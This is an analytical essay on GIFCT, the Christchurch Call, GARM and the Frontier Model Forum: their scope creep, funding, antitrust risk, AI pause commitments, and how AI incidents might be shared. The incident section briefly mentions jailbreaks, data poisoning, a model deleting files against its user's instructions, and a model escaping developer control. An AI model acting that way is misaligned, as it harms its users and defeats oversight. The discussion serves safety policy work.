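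Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole, two academics who contributed to GIFCT's review, found a deeper problem with the list. Governments add groups to it partly for political reasons, and nearly all the groups on it were Islamist. It also names organisations, but many recent attackers had belonged to none. Byman and Meserole wanted explicit criteria that applied to any ideology and covered content as well as groups. Meserole now runs the Frontier Model Forum, which has since faced a similar problem.

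Member companies had doubts about both approaches. They worried that undemocratic governments would press them to adopt national lists, some of which include journalists, activists and opposition parties. Rules about behaviour can also be hard to keep narrow. GIFCT's staff warned that a category for bomb-making instructions could lead to "scope creep", because such instructions also appear in forums about hunting, military training and fireworks.

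GIFCT added three kinds of material: attackers' manifestos, PDFs of terrorist groups' branded publications, and web addresses flagged by Tech Against Terrorism. These additions were much narrower than one idea it had commissioned, a scale from ordinary partisanship to terrorism that would have included non-violent groups. But the web addresses brought government lists back in another form, because Tech Against Terrorism flagged links to far-right groups only if the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand had designated those groups as terrorist. Flagging these links helped correct the bias towards Islamist groups, but it did not address members' other concern, that such lists reflect Western priorities.

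GIFCT announced this expansion five months ahead, gave reasons tied to its purpose and asked outsiders for their views. It is less clear whether GIFCT would ever reverse an expansion. Members can remove individual hashes, for instance when extremists change how they use a piece of content, but GIFCT's history of the taxonomy lists only expansions.

Adding manifestos and publications was the expansion that GIFCT debated most openly, but it has changed the database's contents little. The roughly 200 texts from PDFs make up only one in every 2,000 items. That count may leave out pictures that companies hashed from these documents, because GIFCT would probably classify them as images.

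### What the labels cover now

GIFCT's move away from the UN list has probably mattered more. In 2021, all the labels for behaviour applied only to groups on that list. GIFCT now follows no single government list, and a company can label a hash by the UN-listed group behind the content, by the type of behaviour or by the attack it relates to. The content must still come from a terrorist or violent extremist entity, but no public list defines which entities qualify.

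At the end of 2025, about 92% of hashes had a behaviour label, and 75.62% of those labels, or roughly 1.7 million hashes, marked glorification of terrorist acts. The table converts each behaviour's figure to a share of the whole database and compares it with the 2021 review.

| Label | 2021 review | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 77.2% | about 70% |
| Graphic violence | 14.3% | about 15% |
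| Recruitment and instruction | 1.7% | about 6% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 0.1% | about 2% |
| Attacks that activated the incident protocol | 6.7% | about 13% |

The second column adds up to more than 100% because some hashes have both a label for behaviour and one for an attack.

Glorification made up an even larger share in 2021, so its large share today does not show that the scope has widened. But whose material the category can cover has changed. GIFCT defined it in 2021 as content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates attacks after the fact". A video in which Islamic State boasts of a bombing clearly fits, but a song mourning a dead fighter is much harder to classify if people disagree about whether his group is a terrorist one. The UN list used to settle that question, although often in a biased way, and now the company that adds the hash has to settle it. Context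 also matters, since a terrorist group's logo may appear in its propaganda or on a slide in a professor's lecture.

The wording of another label has become looser too. In 2021 the category for graphic violence covered violence against defenceless people, such as prisoners. GIFCT's report for 2025 describes it as graphic violence related to terrorist or violent extremist events, which could include fighting between armed groups. The new wording may only be shorthand, but if it isn't, the label could cover footage of a civil war that a researcher archives.

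GIFCT says it designed the taxonomy to capture very serious material, with thresholds on which members broadly agree. It also publishes each label's share every year, so outsiders can at least see which categories are growing. The change had some basis in the 2021 review, which said that any expansion should rely on clear labels for behaviour and content or on existing lists. But removing the labels' tie to the UN list was not among the three steps GIFCT said it would take first, and it could widen the database's scope much more than any of them.

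GIFCT also does not report how many hashes come from UN-listed groups, or how many come from Islamist and far-right sources. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the later changes have corrected the bias, which was the main argument for widening the rules. The attack labels provide only partial evidence. The far-right attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo account for about 169,000 hashes, or 7% of the database, but companies could have added the footage from all three under the 2019 rule.

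### Alerts without footage

The first version of the incident protocol required footage of a murder or attempted murder. GIFCT later added two more types of activation, one of which, called an Incident, did not involve sharing hashes. GIFCT's list shows that it first used this type for Amsterdam in July 2021. By the end of August 2025 it had activated the protocol 27 times, including 15 Incidents. GIFCT had therefore widened the protocol well beyond attack footage before revising it that September.

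Fink, GIFCT's executive director, said openly that the revision was "expanding its scope to address a broader range of harms". GIFCT had drawn on an independent review and a working group that included outsiders, and argued that attackers were using digital media in new ways. It also retired all three old activation types, which shows that it can undo parts of the protocol.

The wider triggers probably pose little direct danger to ordinary posts, because only a Perpetrator Content Incident involves sharing hashes. A Digital Footprint Incident carries a different risk because it concerns a person's online activity rather than a particular file. A murderer's online history may also include his friends, and strangers who argued with him, even if few people would defend his own privacy in the days after an attack.

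GIFCT's plans for 2026 point further in this direction. One of its groups is to look at "user journey mapping", which presumably means studying how people move between platforms. Researchers can do this with anonymous totals, and GIFCT has not said that companies will exchange information about named users. If companies did exchange it, GIFCT would need a new answer to the privacy objection.

The war in Gaza showed how hard it can be to apply shared rules during a conflict. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, GIFCT activated the protocol for Sderot, an Israeli town near Gaza, but only as an Incident. Hamas gunmen had filmed some of the killings, but GIFCT did not create a label for hashes of their footage. It does not explain the choice in its published list.

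Hamas is not on the UN's list, so under the founders' original rule members could not have added its videos. The newer rules give companies more discretion, but they also require a group of companies to make judgements on which governments and users bitterly disagree. A narrow list would have spared GIFCT some of these arguments, but it would also have left out a large amount of violent material.

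### The Call's wider agenda

Howell noted that the report of the Call leaders' latest summit also specifically addressed online content about Israel and Gaza, including ways to reduce tension and prevent hatred and violence. She saw "a creep in scope" in the report's broader aims, which included promoting human rights and an open internet as a platform for innovation and social progress. She also pointed out that the Call had extended its work to algorithms and AI.

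The charge that the scope widened is weak in the case of algorithms. Companies promised in 2019 to review whether their algorithms drove people towards extremist material, so the later research on algorithms took up one of the original commitments.

Howell has a better case on human rights and the open internet. The original text mentioned both, but mainly as limits on how signatories should deal with terrorist content. The summit report treated them as goals in their own right. Respecting free speech while removing terrorist videos is a fairly definite task, but making the internet a force for social progress could include almost anything.

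The Call's work on AI falls only partly within its original scope. The Call had good reason to bring in AI companies, since extremists can use AI to make propaganda and platforms can use it to find propaganda. But the Call also said it was working to "realise the positive potential of artificial intelligence", which goes well beyond terrorism.

The Call's leaders announced these aims publicly, and the signatories could object to them. It is hard to accuse the leaders of breaking the terms, because the original text includes a clause on a broader range of harmful content. But that clause could also justify adding nearly any subject connected with online harm.

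A wider agenda would most likely harm the Call by making it less focused. Unlike GIFCT, the Call runs no database, so a new topic does not by itself lead to more removals. But a small organisation that takes up AI, human rights and a war has less time to check whether companies are removing terrorist videos.

A wide agenda also makes success harder to judge. In February 2024 a man set himself on fire outside the Israeli embassy in Washington to protest against American support for Israel, and streamed it on Twitch. The video was still freely available when Howell wrote about it, and she took this as a sign that the Call was failing in its new priority area. But the man attacked nobody else, so it is doubtful that his video counted as terrorist or violent extremist content, and the Call may never have promised to remove it. Howell could still reasonably hold the Call's leaders to account for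 the video, because they had taken up content about Gaza in general.

### From public safety to copied models

The clearest change of scope in frontier AI concerns the copying of models. On 16 February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described its information sharing as a response to risks to public safety and security, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and did not mention competitors copying models.

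A week later the Frontier Model Forum published *Adversarial Distillation*, a paper on that subject. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies often do this legitimately, for instance to make a smaller, cheaper version of their own model. The Forum calls it adversarial when someone does it covertly, often in breach of the original developer's terms.

On 6 April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. The companies reportedly wanted to clamp down on Chinese competitors who were using American models' outputs to gain an edge. The Forum's sharing had therefore begun to serve a commercial purpose as well as a public one.

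Much like Anthropic, the Forum argues that a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. It adds that copied coding skills could make such a model good at hacking, and that copied scientific reasoning could be relevant to chemical or biological weapons.

Others make the case on national security grounds. An article in Just Security argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping copied capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems, and that copying undermines the economic basis of America's lead in AI. Both concerns may be justified, but protecting an economic lead is a different task from protecting the public against a dangerous model.

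If a rival copies a model's skill at summarising contracts and adds strong safeguards of its own, the public is no less safe, but the original developer may lose customers. Forum members who share information about that rival are protecting their business rather than the public. Bloomberg reported that the companies were looking for attempts that break their terms of service, which could well include this one. The Forum's paper isn't limited to dangerous skills either, since it lists general reasoning among the abilities that copiers target.

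The Forum argued publicly that copying was dangerous, but it was Bloomberg's unnamed sources who revealed that companies were sharing information about it. The Forum may not have needed to change its rules to allow this, because its category of threats already included attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and a company could easily put a copier's fraudulent accounts there. GIFCT's glorification label has the same weakness, because companies can stretch a broad category a long way without anyone announcing a new one.

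People whom a company wrongly suspects may have little chance to object. The Forum said in its February update that its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it described no way for users to challenge what companies share about them. Mistakes are likely because, as the Forum concedes, people can also use every copying method it describes for harmless reasons. A researcher who repeatedly asks a model to explain how it graded an answer could look much like someone trying to copy its reasoning. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with frontier AI companies outside its membership, which would spread the effects of such a mistake further.

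Still, commercial protection has not taken over the Forum's work. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs, only one of which is about distillation. The four that followed dealt with incident reporting, AI agent security, multilingual tests for weapons and cyber risks, and AI tools for biology. In June Meserole told Congress in Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* that the organisation worked with its members on large-scale risks to public safety and security, especially those from advanced cyber capabilities.

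The advice that Byman and Meserole gave GIFCT in 2021 would suit the Forum. The Forum could publish explicit criteria for what members may share, and count copying as a safety threat only when the copied ability is dangerous and the copier has left out the safeguards. Companies could still sue other copiers or close their accounts, but they would not use a safety body to do it.

A user telling a chatbot about a planned shooting does not fit easily into any of the Forum's three categories, which cover weaknesses in models, attacks on models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. GIFCT's wider incident protocol comes closer to covering such a case. GIFCT issued an Incident Advisory after the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and AI companies that are members can now take part in exchanges under the protocol after an attack.

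Reporting a user to the police before any attack is a much more serious step. It could save lives, but it could also send officers to the home of someone who was writing a crime novel or describing a frightening thought. An AI company that starts reporting users more readily has widened its own role, even if it belongs to no coalition. It should publish its reporting threshold, and anyone it wrongly reports should be able to find out and object.

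## Did members and funders stay?

The Call's leaders met in Paris in November 2023 and discussed AI and the war in Gaza. Witton (2023) reported in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* that Meta and Google, two of the Call's most important companies, sent no representatives. Macron told the BBC this showed that "they don't want to play anymore".

Meta and Google did not withdraw their signatures from the Call, and both kept their seats on GIFCT's board. They may have lost interest in the summits more than in the practical work on terrorist content. The Call's membership kept rising, to 56 governments and 19 companies by May 2024, but a company that stops attending summits still counts as a supporter, so these figures are a poor measure of members' interest.

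### The end of New Zealand's funding

Ardern's party lost the 2023 election, and Christopher Luxon became prime minister. In May 2024, *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* announced that New Zealand taxpayers would stop paying for the Call on 30 June. A new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would fund the Call's secretariat from 1 July. Ardern would become the Call's unpaid patron.

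Luxon praised the Call and treated the change as the natural next step. ACT, a party in his coalition, complained in *Taxpayers off the hook for Ardern's pet project* (2024) that the previous government had agreed to pay $450,000 to $500,000 a year for Ardern's expenses as special envoy. A spokesperson for the Call told Lynch (2024), a Christchurch broadcaster, that the role was unpaid and that Ardern had claimed no personal expenses, although the Call's budget covered travel and staff when she needed them. Both accounts could be accurate if ACT was quoting a budget for travel and staff.

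The Call lost its main government funder within 18 months of Ardern's resignation. A pledge that depends heavily on one leader is vulnerable to the next election, especially if opponents associate it with that leader.

It wasn't clear who would pay instead. In Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call achievements defended but tech experts question its future* (2024), Luxon said the governments, technology companies and civil society groups that had signed up would be "the source of funding going forward". Abdur Razzuq of the Federation of Islamic Associations thought the change would give the Call more flexibility and let donors decide whether it deserved their support. A month later the foundation still had no employees, and its website mentioned funding pledges without naming the donors. Lynch asked the 12 organisations listed on the website how effective the Call had been, and only UNESCO replied.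 A UNESCO official particularly credited the Call with setting the agenda of global debates about social media.

The foundation did find money. According to the New Zealand Charities Register's *The Christchurch Call Foundation*, it had an income of about NZ$3.7 million (roughly US$2.2 million) in the year to March 2025 and spent about NZ$2.3 million. Its income was somewhat more than half of what GIFCT received in 2025.

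Two of the donors are American charitable foundations. Hewlett Foundation's *Christchurch Call Foundation* records a two-year grant of US$1 million for general running costs, awarded in September 2024. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *The Christchurch Call Foundation* lists a one-year grant from December 2024 to help with the launch and a two-year grant from March 2026 to expand the work. Wolbers had also expected companies such as Meta and Microsoft to contribute, but the register's summary does not break down income by donor, so it does not show whether they did.

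She argues that payment would show which companies were serious about reform, but outsiders can judge this only if they know which companies paid and how much. If most of the money comes from charities, the companies that made the promises still have little at stake.

The grants are also temporary. Hewlett's two-year grant ended in September 2026, and Carnegie's current one lasts until March 2028. A charity that relies on such grants has to keep persuading funders that its work is new and important, which may encourage it to take on more subjects. Hewlett's description of its grant already includes AI governance and "information integrity" alongside terrorist content.

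In January 2025 Meta announced that it was ending its fact-checking programme and relaxing its rules on hateful conduct. In The Spinoff's *What does Mark Zuckerberg’s big pivot mean for the Christchurch Call?* (2025), Paul Ash, the foundation's chief executive, said that Meta had kept its policy on dangerous organisations, the policy that mattered most to the Call, and that he had seen no explicit signs of companies abandoning their commitments. He also said that the Christchurch video had appeared somewhat more often on X after Elon Musk bought the platform and cut its moderation staff, but that X removed copies when the Call contacted it.

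Ash had good reason to be diplomatic, since his organisation needs these companies' cooperation. But his account of X is specific, and it suggests that informal contact can continue after a company loses enthusiasm for the wider project. It also shows the limits of that contact, because the Call was asking X to remove copies of a video that it had promised years earlier to keep off its service.

Some civil society groups have also left. The Internet Governance Project explained in *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023) that governments had no real incentive to improve when nobody enforced the commitments.

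### Is the United States still a supporter?

The United States has already changed its position on the Call once. In 2019 the first Trump administration declined to sign, citing "constitutional concerns". DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* (2019) replied that the text avoided government speech codes and required respect for human rights. The Biden administration joined in 2021. *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021) called countering terrorists' use of the internet a significant priority.

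After Donald Trump returned to office, his administration reviewed American membership of international bodies. In January 2026 the White House announced that federal agencies would stop taking part in and funding 66 of them (*President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, 2026). AP's full list, *These are the 66 global organizations the Trump administration is leaving* (2026), does not include the Call.

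The United States therefore seems to remain a supporter in name, but its absence from the withdrawal list is weak evidence of support. The review covered intergovernmental organisations, conventions and treaties, and the Call is none of these, so officials may never have considered it. Karsu noted in *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations* that reviews of other bodies were continuing.

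The list does include three organisations that do related work: the Global Counterterrorism Forum; the International Institute for Justice and the Rule of Law, with which GIFCT held a workshop on West Africa in 2025; and the Freedom Online Coalition, to which any government on GIFCT's advisory committee had to belong. An administration that leaves all three is unlikely to put much effort into the Call, even if it never formally withdraws.

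The AI pledges have a similar problem. The administration that obtained the White House commitments left office in January 2025, and its successor had no obvious reason to check whether companies were keeping promises made to a political opponent. A voluntary pledge can remain in place after the government that requested it is gone, but the companies may be the only ones still paying attention to whether it is kept.

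### X leaves GIFCT and TikTok joins

GIFCT has relied on its members for money from the start. Paresh Dave's 2024 investigation for WIRED reported that some members gave much more than others and that X had left the board. In 2025 GIFCT made dues compulsory, saying it wanted more sustainable and equitable funding. This reduces free riding, since a company can no longer use the database and the staff's help without paying.

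X left GIFCT altogether that year. GIFCT said that X wanted "to focus on its internal trust and safety efforts", and that it looked forward to working with the company in other ways. This explanation is weak, because dozens of companies run their own safety teams and still belong to GIFCT. The new dues may have influenced X's decision, but GIFCT did not connect the two. A contribution to a body with a budget of under $4 million would also be a small expense for a company of X's size.

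GIFCT could afford the loss, since it took in about $520,000 more than it spent in 2025. The hash database and incident response together cost only $215,588, about 7% of its spending, because the companies do most of the hashing and reviewing themselves. Support for members cost almost six times as much. If more large companies stopped paying, GIFCT could probably keep the database running but would have less money to help small platforms improve their rules and reporting.

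Losing X's information may matter more than losing its money. People often go to X first for news of an attack. X can no longer check uploads against new hashes, and other companies no longer receive hashes of what it finds. X still has legal duties in countries such as Britain, but they do not require it to help its competitors.

GIFCT gained more companies than it lost. Its *Annual & Transparency Report 2024* (2025) put membership at more than 30. A record seven companies, including TikTok, joined in 2025, bringing the total to 39. GIFCT says its members' services have more than five billion monthly users combined.

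According to WIRED, the board failed to admit TikTok in 2023, though the company has since joined. The board at the time included YouTube and Meta, which compete with TikTok for short videos and the advertising that goes with them. That doesn't prove they voted to protect their businesses, but it meant that one of the world's most popular video services stayed outside a system for stopping the spread of terrorist videos. The members and the board still confirm each new member, so companies have a say in whether their rivals can join.

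Since a 2024 rule change, companies can vote for part of the board that spends their dues (GIFCT, 2025). This may also have made membership more attractive.

Regulation probably also helped GIFCT recruit members, even by 2025, when the crisis of 2019 had receded. Several governments now require platforms to deal with terrorist content, and GIFCT offers tools and advice that make this easier. It also tells applicants that membership can improve their credibility with policymakers.

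GIFCT kept growing even as the political climate became less favourable. Jonathan Russell, who chaired GIFCT's advisory committee, wrote in its 2025 report that there was less commitment to global cooperation than in previous years, and that some governments and institutions were dismantling their work against extremism. GIFCT's growth suggests that a coalition offering a useful service can do well even when political interest fades. The Call offers companies fewer practical benefits, and it had more trouble keeping their attention.

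### How a lawsuit can end a coalition

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) shows that a coalition can also collapse while most of its members want to stay. The World Federation of Advertisers launched it in June 2019, a month after the Call, and has said it did so in the wake of the Christchurch attack. Advertisers were also worried because their ads had previously appeared beside illegal or harmful material.

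GARM brought advertisers, agencies and platforms together to agree on definitions of harmful content, including terrorism. An advertiser could then use them to tell a platform where not to place its advertisements. Like GIFCT, GARM provided a common standard and said each company made its own decisions.

In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers in a federal court in Texas. It alleged that they had conspired through GARM to withhold billions of dollars in advertising from Twitter after Musk bought it. X had publicly rejoined GARM weeks earlier. The federation denied wrongdoing but closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources. No court had ruled on whether GARM had broken the law.

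American antitrust law makes this kind of case possible because it treats an agreement among competitors much more strictly than a decision by one company. A carmaker that decides by itself to stop advertising on X has little to fear, but if ten carmakers agree to stop together, X can argue that they organised an illegal boycott. A plaintiff that wins can collect three times its damages, so even a weak case can frighten a small organisation.

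A good purpose does not automatically excuse a restriction on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that such competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

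GIFCT is in a stronger position than GARM was. Its members exchange hashes and then decide separately what to remove, and no company loses advertising because of a match. Its membership decisions are the most open to challenge, because a platform that the board turned away could argue that its competitors had denied it a valuable tool.

AI companies face a more direct threat, because the promise that matters most in an emergency is to stop or delay a product. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers treated company leaders' public support for slowing development as evidence of an illegal agreement among competitors, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026).

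The subscribers will need to show more than a shared opinion, because companies often reach the same conclusion separately. Courts normally want evidence that the companies agreed to act together. If several chief executives each say that AI is moving too fast, they may all believe it. The case would be stronger if they had privately agreed how long each company would delay its next model.

That distinction allows some safety work. Companies can share methods for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons without promising to slow down. But a joint pause would require the kind of agreement hardest to defend, since its whole purpose would be to keep a product off the market for a while.

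The companies disagree about how much antitrust concerns should hold them back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

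The experts' caution is understandable, because a broad exemption would let the largest developers make agreements that hurt their customers or keep out smaller rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's work on copied models shows that safety and commercial interests can overlap closely. An exemption limited to a defined danger and supervised by a public authority would be harder to abuse.

Guidance tells companies when regulators are likely to sue, but it does not normally stop anyone else from suing, including private plaintiffs such as X and the chatbot subscribers. It might make judges more sympathetic to a safety agreement, but a company would still have to pay lawyers to defend the agreement in court. The AI companies can afford this much more easily than the advertisers' federation could, but a small industry body that they jointly fund might not survive the expense.

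### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that pauses on its own avoids most of the antitrust risk, but it may lose customers to competitors that continue. Anthropic faced this problem when it revised its safety framework in February 2026. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if their abilities got ahead of its safety measures. The new version dropped such unilateral commitments.

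Anthropic's main reason was that one company's pause might not make the world safer. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were moving ahead so quickly. The new framework separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises in it to publish regular reports on risk.

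Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models could do. On 18 November 2026 a harsher statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and said it was warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

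The critics have a good point about timing. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise as competition was making a pause more expensive. Anyone who relied on the 2023 framework as a guarantee learned that the company could withdraw it before it was tested. Still, Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, and the critics' case is strongest if a pause by a leading company would persuade others or prompt governments to act.

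Anthropic's October 2024 framework already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Google's framework has a similar condition.

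The reasoning behind these clauses works better for some dangers than for others. If one company releases a model that gives anyone good instructions for making a particular weapon, a second model with the same ability adds less danger, because a would-be attacker can already use the first. But if the danger is that a model might escape its developer's control, a second uncontrolled model is a new source of danger, and the first company's carelessness is no reason for the second to relax. A framework that treats both dangers alike could lead a company to lower safeguards that are still needed.

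Conditional promises can also fail because each developer waits for the others to pause first. Three developers might each promise to pause if the other two do, then all reach a dangerous threshold in the same month. Each could truthfully say that the others had not paused, so all three could continue without breaking a promise. To avoid this, they would have to agree on a date and a way to check that everyone had stopped. Amodei wanted legal protection for these discussions.

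### Leaving a coalition or rewriting a policy

A company can usually change its own policy more easily than it can leave a useful coalition. X lost access to the shared database and to members' alerts when it left GIFCT. Anthropic lost no tool or service when it dropped its promise to pause, and it didn't need any other company to agree. Dropping the promise also removed the standard, whereas GIFCT's rules still applied to the members that stayed after X left.

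A company may find its own safety policy easy to change, but weakening it can bring more embarrassing publicity than leaving a group like GIFCT. GIFCT covered a founder's departure in two polite sentences of its annual report. Anthropic had built much of its reputation on safety, so its change of policy made news and was still drawing criticism nine months later. California's law also requires large developers to explain such changes.

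The Call may be the easiest of all to abandon. Meta and Google missed the Paris summit without having to rewrite a policy or resign from anything. They lost no services and could still call themselves supporters.

An AI safety body would be more likely to keep its members if they lost something valuable by leaving, such as warnings about new attacks on their models. The nuclear industry's institute has similar leverage, since a company that ignores it may pay more for insurance. But the more valuable membership becomes, the more harm the body does when it refuses a competitor of its members, as GIFCT's board did with TikTok. An AI body would need published entry rules, applied by somebody other than the applicant's rivals, to treat applicants fairly and to defend itself if one sued.

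## Can AI incidents be shared as hashes are?

Early warnings about new attacks could give companies a reason to stay in an AI safety body, but only if one company's incident can be turned into something the others can use. Hashes make this easy for terrorist content. A hash identifies an existing file, which stays the same unless somebody edits it. Copies of the file turn up on many services, so one company's work saves effort at the others. Software can compare an upload with the whole database in a moment, and a reviewer who doubts a match can watch the video. Adding a hash also reveals little to rivals, who learn that the company found a terrorist video but nothing about how it recommends posts or sells advertising.

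An AI incident is usually an event that no single file captures. To learn from it, another company may need to know who was using the model, what they asked for, what the model did and why the safeguards failed.

### What companies could share about an incident

When somebody uses a model to commit a crime, the developer can share the account's email and payment details, the user's requests and any harmful files the model produced. Other AI companies could look for the same person, and security firms could look for the files. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) describes fairly unskilled criminals who make money from ransomware written with AI. If they sell the same program to many buyers, a hash of it is as useful as a hash of a video. But the testimony also describes malware that uses a general-purpose model to write harmful functions on demand, and a hash is little help against code that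 may be different every time.

Account details may stay useful for longer, but they are personal data, and the requests may come from private conversations. Sharing them also reveals how the company noticed the user, and other criminals could exploit that if they found out.

A flaw in a model's safeguards is often easier to share. The usual example is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Another company can paste the text into its own model and see within minutes whether it works there too. But attackers can reword a jailbreak as easily as they can crop a video, so the company has to understand how it works, not just block the exact words. Sharing the text is also more dangerous than sharing hashes, because a thief could use working jailbreaks straight away but can do little with a list of hashes.

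A developer that finds a dangerous capability while testing a model, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, can share the test, the score and the method it used to bring out the capability. Rivals can then run the same test. If the model has found flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software need the details before attackers find the same flaws, and may need them more than other AI developers do. This information is commercially sensitive because the results show how good the unreleased model is and may give clues about how the developer trained it.

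Meserole told Congress that the hacking skills of the models released in spring 2026 had caught policymakers off guard, even though the skills followed a trend visible for nearly two years. He wants stronger channels between companies and government, which might help. But most of his evidence for the trend came from published research, so secrecy explains only part of the surprise.

A model may also act against its instructions, for instance by deleting files that its user told it to leave alone. The developer could share what it knows about the cause and a log of the model's actions. Other developers could test their own models on a similar task, but those models were trained differently, and good behaviour in one trial would prove little. A full log might contain a customer's code or details of the developer's research. A two-sentence description would reveal much less and might still be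 enough for another company to design a test.

If thieves steal a model's weights, the victim can share how they got in and which internet addresses and malware they used. Security teams in other industries already exchange this kind of information, and other AI developers could use it to check whether the same thieves had entered their networks. The victim could circulate a hash of the stolen file so that model-hosting sites would recognise an exact copy, but a little extra training would change the file and the hash would no longer match. Sharing would also expose gaps in the victim's defences, and a publicly traded company may worry about its share price.

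Jailbreaks and the traces left by hackers are the closest AI equivalents of hashes. For most other incidents, an engineer has to read a description and work out whether it applies to a different model. A platform can load 100,000 new hashes automatically, but a safety team might need weeks to assess 100 incident descriptions.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all of the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to exchange some of this information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to decide what the agreement should cover and what legal protection it needed. Sharing is voluntary and, so far, limited to the six members.

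The agreement covers attacks on models, weaknesses in models such as data poisoning (where an attacker corrupts a model's training data), and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to act autonomously.

These categories suit jailbreaks, stolen weights and dangerous test results well. They fit less well when a model ignores its instructions in ordinary use, unless the failure also exposes a weakness or a worrying capability. They may also exclude ordinary crime by a user if it involves no attack on the model.

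The Forum has said little about how information moves between companies. Before the agreement, it tried out briefings to tell researchers at other members about several jailbreaks published by Anthropic and reports on misuse published by OpenAI. It has since built what it calls a legal and technical infrastructure for confidential exchange, but it hasn't explained whether this is a database, a mailing list or a series of meetings.

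The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine ways recipients may use shared information, all limited to safety and security. For example, a company may use a shared jailbreak to test its own model or to create training data that fixes a known safety gap.

Such limits should make companies more willing to share, because rivals aren't allowed to use a warning to improve their products. But the limits are hard to enforce. An engineer who learns how a competitor elicited a model's hidden ability can't forget it when she returns to ordinary development. Outsiders also don't know what happens to a company that breaks the rules. One forum commenter could not examine whether or how the Forum would enforce the agreement, because the full text was not public (*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly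 this problem*).

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts about biology and hacking, meaning requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or someone planning harm. Companies probably find such requests harder to handle than obvious jailbreaks, so shared test data could be valuable.

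Unlike GIFCT's annual reports, the update contained no figures. The Forum has not said how many warnings its members exchanged, which companies contributed or how quickly anyone acted. In May it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any.

The Forum could publish how many shared jailbreaks also worked on another member's model, and how long that member took to fix the problem, without revealing any prompts or naming a company. These numbers would be more useful than a simple count of warnings, since one good warning can matter more than many trivial ones.

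The Forum's limited membership is a larger problem, because an attacker whom all six members have shut out can try a developer that never received the warning. In May the Forum was still working on its plan to include other frontier companies.

### Lantern and signals about people

The Tech Coalition, an industry body that works against online child sexual abuse, runs Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about accounts that may endanger children. Lantern is somewhere between the hash database and what AI companies would need, because computers can easily match many of its signals but people have to interpret them.

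A moderator at company A might see an adult ask a child to continue their conversation on company B's service, and share the username the adult gave. Company B can find an account with that name in seconds, but the match proves very little, because the username may belong to someone else and company B may not be able to see the conversation that alarmed the moderator. With a video hash, company B could at least look at its own copy of the video.

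The Global Network Initiative warns that signals such as usernames increase the risk of identifying the wrong person. It thinks Muslims, LGBTQ+ people and speakers of minority languages are more likely to suffer from such mistakes, and that small platforms are less able to check what they receive. Some banks are exploring whether they could contribute signals about fraud or child exploitation, although many have less experience than technology companies of protecting users' rights. The Initiative suggests several safeguards, including storing less data, preventing members from downloading the database in bulk and having people review high-risk signals.

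BSR, the consultancy that assessed GIFCT, also assessed Lantern's effects on human rights. It recommended that the Tech Coalition publish how many signals proved unsubstantiated and how many accounts companies had removed by mistake. It also recommended disclosing what governments had asked for and how the Coalition and its members had responded.

BSR warned that openness might teach offenders how to manipulate the system, keep away companies that fear lawsuits, and lead governments to press companies for users' data. It suggested publishing some information and showing more sensitive details only to a selected group.

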